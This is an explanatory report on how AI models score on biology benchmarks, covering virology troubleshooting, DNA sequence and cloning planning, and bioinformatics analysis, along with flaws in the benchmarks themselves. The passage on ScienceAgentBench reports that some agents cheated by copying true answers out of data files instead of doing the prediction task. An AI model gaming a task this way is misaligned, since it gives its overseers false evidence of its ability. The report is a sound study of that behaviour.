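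Despite these reservations, *BenchBench-Protocol* most convincingly answers Ho and Berg's complaint about artificial errors. It is based on decisions that working scientists made for their own purposes, and unlike Labwork Bench, it has a published method that others can criticise.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the most widely quoted comparison between models and specialists in this area. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. It covers practical problems in virology experiments, some of which include images. Help with these problems can speed up medical research or assist someone with harmful aims, so developers run the VCT mainly as a safety test.

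The launch post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. When o3 answered the same questions as each expert, it outscored 94% of the experts, which would be 34 of the 36 who took part.

An average of 22% makes virologists look incompetent, which they are not. The main reason for the low figure is the scoring. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the test-taker has to select every true one and no false ones. There is no credit for getting most of them right. Someone who judges each statement correctly with probability p, and whose mistakes are independent of one another, gets a question with k statements right with probability

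p^k

With six statements, a person who is right about each one 80% of the time gets full credit on only 26% of the questions. Turning the formula round gives a rough idea of what the scores mean for single statements, again assuming six per question:

| | Date | VCT score | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 2025 | 22.1% | 78% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | 84% |
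| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 53.5% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | 91% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% | 92% |

The dates are release dates. The scores for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an independent tracker, and those for the three newest models come from SecureBio. SecureBio's scores for the two Astra models exclude the questions each model refused, and its score for GPT-5.6 Sol is the better result from two versions, one of them without safety restrictions. Small differences between scores in the table may therefore not reflect differences in ability.

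The difficulty of the questions also lowered the experts' scores. The question writers aimed for practical problems whose answers nobody could find online, so internet access was of limited use. A specialist who had never encountered a particular problem in the lab would have had to guess, and under this scoring, random guessing gets only one six-statement question in 64 right.

The comparison is still fair, since the models faced the same rule. By this estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra misjudges about 8% of the statements and the experts misjudged about 22%. That is a big advantage, but it is less startling than the gap between their scores of 61% and 22%.

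Models might also have picked up on clues in how the statements were written. SecureBio made a second version, VCT-v2, that is more resistant to these clues. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score as about 61% on both versions, so for this model at least, the clues in the original explain very little of the score.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the VCT but lower on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step up in the model's biological abilities. Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than ProtocolQA because it covers practical knowledge that isn't written down in the usual places. But they were wary of concluding from any multiple-choice test that a model would help someone do lab work.

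### Evidence, habit and hand skill

Sivakumar and colleagues reviewed the answers that lost marks on *BenchBench-Protocol*. Models did comparatively well when they had to reason from experimental evidence to a conclusion, such as deciding which results a scientist can still trust when a control sample that should have shown no signal shows one. They did worse when a question called for an expert's sense of which explanation was most likely or which approach was best. Sivakumar and colleagues think this may explain why models had more trouble with troubleshooting and adaptation, though their review was informal and not a controlled comparison.

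In the EcoRI case, any good model can list five reasons why the DNA stayed uncut, but a technician who has worked in the same laboratory for years knows that the enzyme in the door of the old freezer is always the problem. Nobody has written that down, so the model can't take it into account unless someone mentions it. Giving the model such details would help more here than improving the model. *BenchBench-Protocol* allows only a single answer, and Sivakumar and colleagues expect scores might improve if models could first ask about the available reagents, instruments and time.

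The subject of the protocol made less difference than the type of question. All nine models scored higher on molecular biology and cloning than on any of the other fields with more than a handful of tasks, but usually by only a few points. Claude Opus 5 got 64% there and 56% on preparing samples for DNA and RNA sequencing, with overlapping margins of error. The 26 molecular biology tasks may just have been easier. It is also possible that the field has more standard procedures, which manufacturers document thoroughly, so that less of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. (Designing the DNA constructs themselves is a separate task with its own tests.)

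Most of these benchmarks also describe the failure in words, such as "The gel showed only uncut plasmid", so some of the interpretation has already been done. A scientist has a photograph of a gel with a few smeared bands and has to decide what it shows before looking for a cause. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine wet-lab tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as normal in such work, and warns that tests built from the images chosen for scientific papers may miss them.

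Ho and Berg discuss what researchers call somatic tacit knowledge, which people get through repeated practice, such as how hard to press a pipette or how cells look shortly before they die. Written tests hardly measure it. Ho and Berg think that sceptics may somewhat overstate its importance. Expert virologists don't seem to regard it as a much bigger obstacle to misuse than other obstacles, and not all unwritten knowledge is physical. The need to mix the enzyme, for instance, is easy to put into words, and a model can warn about it. Trials with people at the bench would need to test whether the warning is enough for a beginner to get the experiment to work.

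## Can AI work with DNA sequences and plan molecular cloning?

By late 2026, AI agents that could run code usually edited DNA sequences correctly but mostly failed to plan complete cloning experiments. On the largest test of such planning, the best model wrote a workable protocol in 27% of attempts. Most of the failed protocols had unsuitable primers.

### Primers, enzymes and single letters

DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. It normally has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A always opposite T and C opposite G. In molecular cloning, a biologist puts a piece of DNA, often a gene, into a carrier such as a plasmid, for example to attach a fluorescent label to a protein. The classic method has four steps:

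1. The biologist copies the gene by PCR. Two primers, each about 20 letters long, bind at either end of the gene and mark the stretch to copy.
2. Restriction enzymes, such as EcoRI, cut the gene and the plasmid at specific short sequences and leave ends that fit together.
3. Another enzyme, ligase, joins the pieces into a ring.
4. Bacteria take up the ring and multiply it, and the biologist sequences a few samples to check the result.

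A single wrong letter can spoil the design. For example, a cell reads the 12 letters ATGGAATTCTGC in threes (ATG, GAA, TTC, TGC) and makes a chain of four amino acids. The letters also contain GAATTC, the sequence that the enzyme EcoRI cuts. If the fourth letter changes from G to T, the second triplet becomes TAA, a stop signal, so the protein ends after one amino acid. EcoRI also no longer cuts there. If the fourth letter is missing, every triplet after the first changes. Some errors in a plasmid of 5,000 letters are harmless, but the biologist may need days to find out whether a particular error is.

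### SeqQA and why code helps

SeqQA, the sequence test in LAB-Bench, has textbook-style multiple-choice questions. A model may have to count the pieces an enzyme would cut a sequence into, translate DNA into protein, or pick the right primers for PCR.

Two common operations are easy to do by hand on the 12 letters above. GC content is the share of letters that are G or C, which here is three Gs and two Cs out of 12, or 42%. The reverse complement is the other strand, read in its own direction. Writing the sequence backwards gives CGTCTTAAGGTA, and swapping each letter for its partner gives GCAGAATTCCAT. This strand also contains GAATTC, which is why EcoRI cuts both.

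Finding the reverse complement of a 3,000-letter plasmid means swapping every letter for its partner and reversing the order. A language model that answers directly has to write out every letter, although it processes text in chunks that often cover several letters. At 99.9% accuracy per letter, with independent errors, it would get a 12-letter sequence right 99% of the time but a 3,000-letter one only 5% of the time. A line of Python gives the exact answer every time. Small errors matter less for GC content, the percentage of letters that are G or C, because miscounting a few letters out of 3,000 hardly changes the result.

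In 2024, models without tools scored far below humans on SeqQA. These are some of the later scores:

| | Conditions | SeqQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, 2024 | Any tools except AI chat | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Agent with tools | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, December 2024 | Trained agent with cloning software, many attempts | 89% |
| GPT-5, 2025 | Not stated | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | No search or bioinformatics tools | 85% |

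The human and GPT-5 scores come from Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* (2025), and the Opus 4.5 score comes from Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools did about as well as a much stronger model without tools a year later. The comparison is rough because the testers didn't all use the same questions.

The Llama result, from *Aviary*, shows how much of the work software can do. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, solved 1% of the questions before FutureHouse trained it on successful solutions. FutureHouse then had it attempt each question repeatedly and took the most common answer, which was right 86% of the time with 32 attempts and 89% with 945. At the prices of the time, 945 attempts cost about 62 cents. The agent had to learn that SeqQA numbers the letters of a sequence from 1, while the agent's software numbers them from 0. The human experts did not have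 the same software, so the agent's ten-point lead is little evidence that it understands DNA better than they do.

### Cloning Scenarios

The 41 Cloning Scenarios in LAB-Bench are longer problems based on real laboratory notebooks. In 2024, all the models scored far below the human participants. Some beat chance on the questions they answered, but Rodriques attributed this to declining the hard questions and guessing on the easier ones.

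According to Concordia AI, two models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had passed the human score by autumn 2025. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76% without specialist software. The test has at most 41 questions, so the margin of error is at least 13 points.

Laurent and colleagues note that models have overtaken the human score, but repeat the warning that it was a low bar. They add that each question is multiple-choice and covers only a narrow part of its scenario. A model can therefore do well without being able to plan the experiment. Rodriques had expected high accuracy on these questions to be enough to show that a model was a useful assistant, but later tests of complete designs suggest this was too optimistic.

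### SeqQA2 and its checking programs

SeqQA2, the replacement in LABBench2, has 20 kinds of task, each with its own checking program.

The simulated PCR that checks a model's primers works roughly as follows:

1. It searches the DNA for the first primer.
2. It searches further along for the reverse complement of the second primer, which binds to the opposite strand.
3. It takes everything from the first match to the end of the second as the product.
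4. It checks whether the product covers the region the question asked for.

Suppose the task is to copy all of ATGGAATTCTGC with four-letter primers, which are far too short for a real PCR. The program accepts the primers ATGG and GCAG because it finds ATGG at the start of the sequence and CTGC, the reverse complement of GCAG, at the end. A model might mistakenly copy the last four letters and propose CTGC as the second primer. The program would then search for the reverse complement of CTGC, which is GCAG, find nothing, and mark the answer wrong.

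Laurent and colleagues report that models did slightly better when sequences were pasted into the question, though models that could open files did nearly as well with those. Models did very badly when they had to find the sequence themselves, even with search tools, which fits their poor results on biological databases in general.

GPT-5.2 scored 9.5% on SeqQA2 when it had neither the sequences nor any tools, and 11.5% when Generality Labs reran the test. These low scores are weak evidence that the model can't work with DNA, because it would have had to recall each gene's sequence from memory, which hardly any biologist could do either. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading the sequence and giving it to the model.

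Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest average on the LABBench2 leaderboard, at 44%. In June 2026 the leaderboard had Gemini 3 Pro first with 52.5%, apparently because it ranked models by their best run instead of their average. The averages seem to mix the different ways of supplying the DNA, so they probably understate what a model can do when it has the sequence and can run code. They are also out of date, as Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks* page shows no new results since March 2026.

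Scores differed widely between tasks, which an overall score doesn't show. All the models did worst when they had to find or change a particular short stretch within a longer sequence, as in designing primers or identifying an amino acid. They did better on measures of the whole sequence, such as how repetitive it is or how well it lines up with another one, probably because being one letter off barely affects these measures but makes a primer or an amino acid completely wrong. Tools helped most with calculations such as GC content and the speed of enzyme reactions. They also brought the models' scores closer together, so access to code mattered more than the choice of model on many of these tasks.

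### CloningQA

CloningQA, also in LABBench2, requires a complete cloning plan. The model has to choose or design every piece of DNA, select the enzymes, and write the steps in a simple formal language. A program then checks the individual parts and simulates the procedure to see whether it produces the right construct.

The tasks cover three standard methods: the cutting and joining described above, Gibson assembly, and Golden Gate assembly. In Gibson assembly, neighbouring pieces share a short sequence at their ends, and a mixture of enzymes fuses them there. Golden Gate assembly uses enzymes that cut a few letters to the side of the sequence they recognise, so the designer can choose the letters at each cut and make several pieces join in only one order.

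Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest average score, 36%, equivalent to five of the 14 tasks. The 95% interval for five out of 14 is 16% to 61%, so the model might be able to do as few as one-sixth of such tasks or more than half. The best single run was Gemini 3 Pro's, at 43%, or six tasks. A difference of one task is far too small to determine which model is better.

Refusals also lower some of the scores. GPT-5.2 solved four of the 14 tasks in Generality Labs' rerun, the same as in the original results, but it refused about 40% of the tasks (five or six) because of biosecurity concerns. It therefore solved about half of the tasks it attempted.

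Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on CloningQA when the DNA came in files than when it was pasted as text, but this was not the case on SeqQA2. Many CloningQA sequences are 3,000 letters or longer. A model can load a file straight into a program, but with pasted text it may have to copy out the whole sequence first and can make mistakes.

### BenchBench-Cloning

Fourteen tasks are too few to measure planning. In October 2026, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues published a larger test, *BenchBench-Cloning*, with 65 tasks, most of them based on the notebooks of scientists who use Benchling.

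In 50 of the tasks, the scientist has already decided what to build and the agent has to write the protocol. One task is to replace a green fluorescent protein with a red one and change a single amino acid in the protein attached to it. The agent gets the sequences of up to eight starting plasmids, notes on the materials, and a protocol language with 42 operations. It can also use Python and standard DNA software. A simulator then carries out the submitted protocol. The protocol passes only if it ends with one isolated product that exactly matches the hidden target sequence, but any valid route to that product counts.

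In the other 15 tasks, which come mostly from published studies, the agent gets a scientific aim and has to decide which constructs would achieve it. Each model made ten attempts at every protocol task and five at every design task.

| Model | Protocols that passed | Protocol tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | Construct designs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.0% | 72% | 42.7% |
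| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.0% | 58% | 25.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16.4% | 66% | 41.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 15.6% | 60% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15.2% | 42% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 6.2% | 34% | 26.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.4% | 32% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.0% | 16% | 24.0% |

Astra scored 27%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 35%. Gemini 4 Argon refused 104 of its 500 protocol attempts. Excluding those refusals, it would have scored 19%, the same as Opus 5.5. There is no human baseline. Sivakumar and colleagues say people often make errors in cloning plans, so an expert would probably not score 100% on the first attempt either.

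### Why the protocols failed

The simulator records the first error that stops each protocol. Adding up its records for all eight models gives 3,450 failed attempts:

| First error | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable primers | 2,431 | 70% |
| No single product in the final tube | 594 | 17% |
| No protocol submitted | 186 | 5% |
| Another laboratory step failed | 111 | 3% |
| Protocol not in a readable format | 104 | 3% |
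| Wrong final sequence | 24 | 1% |

Only 24 protocols failed because of a wrong final sequence, while 544 passed, so about 96% of those that reached the end had every letter right. Protocols that failed earlier may also have contained sequence errors, since the simulator stops at the first error. With code to run, the models could handle exact sequences, but they had more trouble with how the molecules would behave.

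Many of the bad primers matched the right sequence but couldn't work as a pair. Both primers have to bind in the same tube at the same temperature, which depends partly on their GC content. A rule of thumb for short primers is

binding temperature in °C ≈ 2 × (number of A and T) + 4 × (number of G and C)

A 12-letter primer with five Gs and Cs has a calculated melting temperature of 34 °C, and one with nine has 42 °C. If the tube is cool enough for the first to bind, the second may also stick to the wrong places. In other pairs from the benchmark, the two primers would have stuck to each other instead of the DNA, and some single primers would have folded back on themselves.

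The agents had access to Primer3, a standard program that can detect these problems, so many probably either didn't check their primer pairs or used different limits from the simulator's. The simulator may also be too strict, since real PCRs sometimes work with imperfect primers. The benchmark includes no lab tests to show how many rejected protocols would have worked.

When a plan failed to give a single product, the cause was a mistake that an experienced cloner would expect. If the two ends of a cut plasmid fit each other, the plasmid can close up again without the new gene. Cloners usually prevent this by removing the phosphate groups from the plasmid's ends, but the agents often left out that step. Some agents also assumed that a gene with two identical ends would go in the right way round, when about half the copies would go in backwards.

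Others overlooked methylation, the chemical tags that bacteria add to their DNA. Many laboratory strains tag the sequence GATC. The enzyme XbaI cuts TCTAGA, but if the next two letters are TC, the site overlaps a GATC and the tag blocks the enzyme. A text search finds the site but doesn't show that the enzyme won't cut it. Methylation was the main difficulty in 11 of the 50 protocol tasks, more than any other problem.

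*Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) found a related weakness in agents that reconstructed methods for preparing DNA for sequencing. The agents often identified the steps but struggled to work out which molecules existed between them. Planning a cloning experiment requires this ability, because the product of each reaction determines what the next one can do.

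### Picking a good plan from several

Astra solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once in ten attempts, but solved only two on every attempt. The models can therefore often find a valid route, but they don't do so reliably.

Repeated attempts could be useful in practice because the scientist in these tasks already knows the target sequence, so a laboratory with a similar simulator could run every candidate protocol and discard those that fail. At GPT-6.1 Sol's average cost of 46 cents an attempt, ten protocols would cost $4.60, and at least one of the ten would pass on about two thirds of the tasks. A single attempt by Astra costs $2.08 and passes on about a quarter. Letting the agent use the simulator as it works might be even better, since it could then correct its own primers, but Sivakumar and colleagues did not test this.

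### Deciding what to build

A simulator is less help when the scientist hasn't decided which constructs to make. One design task involves an experiment to test whether ribosomes, which build proteins, sometimes read past a stop signal. The experiment uses luciferase, a light-producing firefly enzyme, and needs five constructs. Of the 39 sets that the models submitted, 38 had the same four constructs built correctly, but none had the fifth, a control with an extra stop signal in the luciferase gene. Without this control, the scientist can't tell whether the light comes from ribosomes that read past the first stop or from ribosomes that started again after it. The second possibility appeared in several models' answers, but without a construct to test it.

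In another task, models had to remove a hidden sequence from each of two related constructs. Astra and Sol removed it from the first construct in every attempt, but no model removed it from the second. On a task that required the smallest useful set of constructs, Astra and Sol designed eight every time, while most of the other models correctly submitted four.

The design scores are less certain than the protocol scores. There are only 15 tasks, so Astra's 43% has an interval of 23% to 64%. Some submissions with correct sequences failed because of poor record-keeping, such as a missing list of DNA to order. On ten of the tasks, Astra also marked the written plans, including its own. Among plans that had passed the automatic checks, it failed two of its own 28 and 32 of the other models' 114. Astra's plans may have been better, but if it had failed them at the same rate as the others', its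 design score would have dropped by about eight points. It would still have led the benchmark overall.

Sivakumar and colleagues warn that a failed submission usually reads like a complete plan, with plausible primers and a confident justification. An experienced molecular biologist might notice a missing control or a plasmid that will close up on itself, but a beginner, who is more likely to rely on the model, probably wouldn't until the experiment failed.

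## Can AI complete a defined bioinformatics analysis?

By spring 2026, the best AI agents could complete most bioinformatics analyses that had a clear question and one right answer. On CompBioBench, a set of 100 such tasks, four leading agents scored between 78% and 83%. Agents were less dependable than these scores suggest. On other tests, agents sometimes kept analyzing damaged data, and the same agent could get different results from the same files.

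### From read counts to a list of genes

One of the most common analyses finds the genes whose activity differs between two groups of samples. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) gives agents data from *Candida parapsilosis*, a yeast that can infect people. It can live as free-floating cells or in a biofilm, a layer of cells stuck to a surface, and the agent has to list the genes that are more or less active in the biofilm.

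Cells copy their active genes into RNA. A sequencing machine reads millions of short pieces of this RNA from each sample, and software matches each piece to a gene. The result is a table of counts, with a row for each gene and a column for each sample. Suppose three free-floating samples have 100, 110 and 120 reads for one gene, and three biofilm samples have 420, 440 and 460. The averages are 110 and 440, so the gene is about four times as active in the biofilm. Analysts usually report this as a log2 fold change:

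log2(440 / 110) = 2

To get from the table to a list of genes, the analyst has to make several choices:

1. Which samples to keep. A sample may look so unlike the rest of its group that something probably went wrong in the lab, but dropping it can change the result.
2. Which genes to test. Analysts usually leave out genes with hardly any reads.
3. How to correct for the total number of reads, which is called normalisation. If the machine read twice as many pieces from one sample, every gene in it will seem twice as active.
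4. Whether to adjust for other differences, such as samples prepared on different days.
5. Which statistical method to use.
6. Where to put the cut-off for a real difference.

The cut-off matters because the analyst tests so many genes at once. If a yeast had 6,000 genes and none of them really differed, about 300 would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The usual correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks all m genes by p-value and keeps the top k, where k is the last rank that satisfies

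p-value at rank k ≤ 0.05 × k / m

If 600 of the 6,000 genes make the list, the last of them must have a p-value of 0.005 or less.

DESeq2, a popular program for this analysis, does its own normalisation and needs raw counts to estimate how reliable each difference is. Chance alone makes a count of 10 vary by about a third and a count of 1,000 by about 3%, and normalising the data first hides the size of the original counts. The program still produces a normal-looking table from normalised data, but the p-values are wrong.

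Because the analysis involves many choices, a question like "How many genes differ?" has a single right answer only if it specifies them, and many benchmark questions have not done so.

### Tests of writing code

Analysts do most of this work by writing code, and the early benchmarks tested that skill. *BioCoder* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,269 functions (short pieces of a program that each do one job) from bioinformatics software, plus 253 exercises from the teaching site Rosalind. The model writes each function from a description. For the functions from real software, a test program runs the model's version and the original on the same random inputs and compares the outputs.

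GPT-4 did best, getting 45% of the Java functions and 38% of the Python functions right on its first attempt when the prompt included only the surrounding code that the function needed. When the prompt included all the surrounding code, its scores fell to 6% and 13%. Across all the models, about 91% of the tests failed because the code had invalid syntax or crashed, which a user would easily notice, and fewer than 5% failed because the code ran but gave the wrong output.

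*ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires the model to write a whole program for each of 102 tasks, taken from 44 published papers in bioinformatics, chemistry, geography and psychology. A trained person took about three hours to adapt existing code for one task, while an agent could usually produce a meaningful draft in ten minutes.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly doubled its success rate, to 32% with three attempts per task, when it could run its program, read the error messages and try again. OpenAI's o1-preview reached 42% at more than ten times the cost. Claude struggled to use the extra tools in a more elaborate harness, which had a web browser and file-editing commands. Its score fell to 22%, and the runs cost 17 times as much. In bioinformatics and chemistry, most failures were in processing the data and building statistical models from it.

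Some agents also cheated when asked to train a model and predict the answers for a test set. They sometimes found the true answers in the data files and reported those. Chen and colleagues replaced the answers with dummy values and removed a few data points from the test sets, so that code memorised from the original project would give the wrong output.

### BixBench

BixBench, from FutureHouse and the company ScienceMachine, tests the conclusion of an analysis instead of the code. Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (*Announcing BixBench*, 2025) collected 53 real analyses from bioinformaticians, each with its data, its code and the hypothesis it addressed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions from each analysis, and human analysts approved, edited or rejected them, leaving 296 questions. The agent gets the data and a computer with the necessary software installed.

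In March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 9%. With multiple-choice options, they did only slightly better than random guessing, and about as well as they did without doing any analysis. They did worse than guessing when they could also choose "insufficient information", because they chose it so often. Running the analysis ten times and taking the most common answer did not help. Telling the agent not to draw plots helped a little, because the models seemed to get confused by their own figures.

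*Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (February 2026), from the company Phylo, reported scores of 52% for Phylo's own agent, Biomni Lab, and about 40% for general agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Phylo thought these scores were too low to match its users' experience with the agents, so it reviewed the wrong answers to find out why.

### What was wrong with the questions

The agents caused some failures themselves, for example by confusing genes that had become more active with genes that had become less active. But many questions did not give enough information for anyone to reach the expected answer. One was about "benign" genetic variants but did not specify whether to count those a database labels "likely benign". Others left open which of two standard methods to use for finding groups of related genes.

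Some of the reference answers were also wrong. The original analyst had run DESeq2 on already normalised data, removed samples without mentioning it, or used a different file from the one named in the question.

Phylo and a group of domain experts therefore put together a cleaned subset, BixBench-Verified-50. They discarded some faulty questions and repaired others. According to its dataset card, *BixBench-Verified-50*, 17 of the 50 questions have revised wording or answers. Phylo then tested the same four agents again:

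| Agent | Full BixBench | Cleaned subset | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 37 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 36 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% | 26 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% | 23 |

The agents had not changed, so apart from some random variation, the gain came from the questions. Repairs cannot explain all of it, because revising 17 of the 50 questions could raise an agent's score by at most 34 points. Biomni Lab and Edison Analysis gained more than that, so the subset probably also left out questions they had been failing.

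Some of the repairs made the questions easier as well as fairer. The dataset card lists "specifying tools or methods based on the groundtruth" among the changes. Choosing a method is a large part of an analyst's skill, and questions that specify one no longer test it.

Phylo also had an interest in the outcome, because it cleaned the test after studying how its own product had failed. Edison Analysis, a competitor, gained almost as much from the cleaning, which is some evidence that the changes did not simply favor Phylo's product.

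### Better models, harnesses or questions?

By later in 2026, several companies reported about 90% on the cleaned subset. Going from 17% to 90% in little more than a year looks like an enormous improvement in AI. The scores of agents built on Claude models show how much else changed:

| Agent | Score | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in FutureHouse's harness | 17% | |
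| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 39.5% | Model and harness |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, cleaned subset | 65.3% | Questions |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Axon, cleaned subset | 89.2% | Harness and answer format |

The change of model can explain at most the 22-point difference between the first two rows, and a better harness may explain some of it. The version of the test may also have changed, since Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* lists 205 questions in the full BixBench. But the 22 points probably understate how much the models improved, because a better model gains no points on questions with wrong answer keys.

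Mirror Physics attributes its agent Axon's lead over plain Opus 4.6 to a better harness. But the company scored Axon on multiple-choice questions, while Phylo describes BixBench as a short-answer test. Format made a large difference in bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark*, where another company's agent got 71% of the cleaned questions right in free text, 85% in multiple choice when it could decline to answer, and 90% when it had to pick an answer. If the multiple-choice format also raised Axon's score by 19 points, only about five points of its 24-point lead came from the harness.

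The top agents now score too close together for 50 questions to separate them, whichever format they use. K-Dense, also a vendor, reported 45 right out of 50, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. The bio-xyz agent averaged 90% over 11 runs, but its best run scored 96%, so a company that published only its best run would seem to have a clearly better product.

The cleaned subset still has some doubtful questions. Axon consistently missed one about bacteria because it used a file supplied with the data. The file had been generated with software set for organisms with two copies of each chromosome, but bacteria normally have one. Two other questions concern how much cancer cells depend on a gene. In the database they use, a more negative score means greater dependence, so the sign of a correlation with "essentiality" can be read either way. Phylo lists confusion about the direction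 of such scores as a gap in the agents' knowledge, while Mirror Physics blames the wording. When Mirror Physics clarified all three questions, Axon answered them correctly.

FutureHouse did not publish a human score for comparison at launch. Phylo compared agents with people on 15 longer analyses, using rubrics that credit sound steps as well as the result. Senior scientists from drug companies scored 68.5 and junior scientists 48.5. Biomni Lab scored 65.0, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 47.8. These are early results on a small set of analyses, and Phylo makes Biomni Lab.

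### Complete pipelines and damaged data

BixBench questions have short answers, whereas BioAgent Bench, which includes the yeast analysis, requires the agent to run a complete pipeline and produce a table of results. Its ten tasks include finding the mutation that causes cystic fibrosis in a family, identifying the virus in a sick dolphin's faeces, and comparing muscle cells from before and after exercise. Each task had to run in under four hours on 48 GB of memory, so most analyses that start from raw human sequencing data were too large to include.

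The main score is the completion rate, the share of required steps that the agent finished. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 100%, Gemini 3 Pro 97% and GPT-5.2 92.5%. GLM-4.7, the best model with downloadable weights, reached 82.5%. Its score matters to hospitals that cannot send patients' data to an outside company.

These figures don't show that the results were right. The grader, GPT-5.1, checked the final table and the names of the agent's output files, and was instructed to prioritize completion over correctness. An agent that ran every step with a bad setting could still get 100%.

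The benchmark does allow a cleaner comparison of harnesses, because Fa and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks in different software. Opus 4.5's score varied little, with 100% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, 96% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 93% in the open-source OpenCode. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 97% in Codex CLI to 68% in OpenCode, while Qwen3-Coder rose from 0% to 63%. A weaker model's poor score may therefore reflect the software around it more than the model itself.

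The most useful part of the study is what happened when the researchers interfered with the tasks in three ways.

Researchers corrupted some of the input files, and the agent detected the problem in seven of ten tasks. But in at least three of those seven, it mentioned the damage and carried on anyway, for example by switching to another analysis. In the cystic fibrosis task, the researchers had scrambled the family information, and the agent missed this and reported a wrong result. A human analyst would probably have seen that the family described in the instructions did not match the one in the file.

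They also added decoy files, which the agent wrongly used in two of the ten tasks. In one, it loaded every file whose name had the right ending, including the genome of an unrelated organism. In the other, it searched for bacteria in a database of viruses.

Finally, they put 800 to 1,900 words of relevant-sounding but unnecessary background before the instructions. The average completion rate fell by 28 points. In three tasks, including the yeast analysis, the agent restated the task several times and stopped without finishing anything. In another task, its completion rate rose by 75 points, but the added background is very unlikely to be the reason. Each condition had only one run per task, so the individual results are very noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain why the agent finished nothing in three of ten tasks. Scientists who paste a long project description into their request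 may get worse results than those who include only what the task requires.

### The same data, different results

Fa and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 repeat most of the tasks four times with nothing changed. They compared the lists of genes, pathways or species from each pair of runs with the Jaccard index:

overlap = items on both lists / items on either list

Two lists of 100 genes that share 50 have an overlap of 50 / 150, or 0.33. The average overlap for the nine repeated tasks is 0.48. Fa and colleagues give 0.43, apparently because they counted the task they did not repeat as zero. The yeast analysis was very stable, with an overlap of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.995 between the numbers in the tables. The Alzheimer's analysis, which compares three types of mice, had an overlap of 0.16, and the muscle-cell analysis had 0.11.

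Some of this instability is harmless. The overlap was 0.004 on a task that compares bacterial genomes, but the index compared written descriptions of gene groups, and two runs could describe the same group in different words. The muscle-cell result is more worrying. There, the agent must sort thousands of individual cells into groups, identify the cell type in each group, and compare gene activity within each type, so a small change in the grouping affects both later steps.

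Newer models also seem to be weak at single-cell analysis. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 60.6% on SingleCellBench, which has 195 problems on standard steps such as labelling cell types. It scored 72.5% on problems that also involve where in a tissue the genes are active.

Even data retrieval can vary between identical runs. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* (acribbs) describes an Anthropic case study in which leading models retrieved the same virus dataset in three different ways across three such runs. Average scores don't show this inconsistency, because an agent that is right on half its runs scores the same as one that always solves the same half of the problems.

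### CompBioBench

Genentech's scientists wrote questions for CompBioBench whose answers are known before anyone analyses the data, which helps avoid disputes over the right answer. They created artificial data, altered real data in a known way, or removed or scrambled the labels on real samples so that the agent has to work them out. In a hypothetical example, they could swap the labels of a man's and a woman's sample and ask which two were swapped. Genes on the Y chromosome would reveal the answer, whichever program the agent used.

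The agents start with an almost empty computer and have to find and install the software and reference data themselves. *Agentic systems are adept at solving well-scoped, verifiable problems in computational biology* reports these results:

| Agent | All 100 tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (GPT-5.4) | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 82% | 49% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 81% | 69% |
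| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 78% | not stated |

The first three agents are within two tasks of each other, so they are effectively tied. The newer Opus 4.7's lower score isn't evidence that it was worse. The gaps are wider on the hardest tasks, but there are fewer of those tasks.

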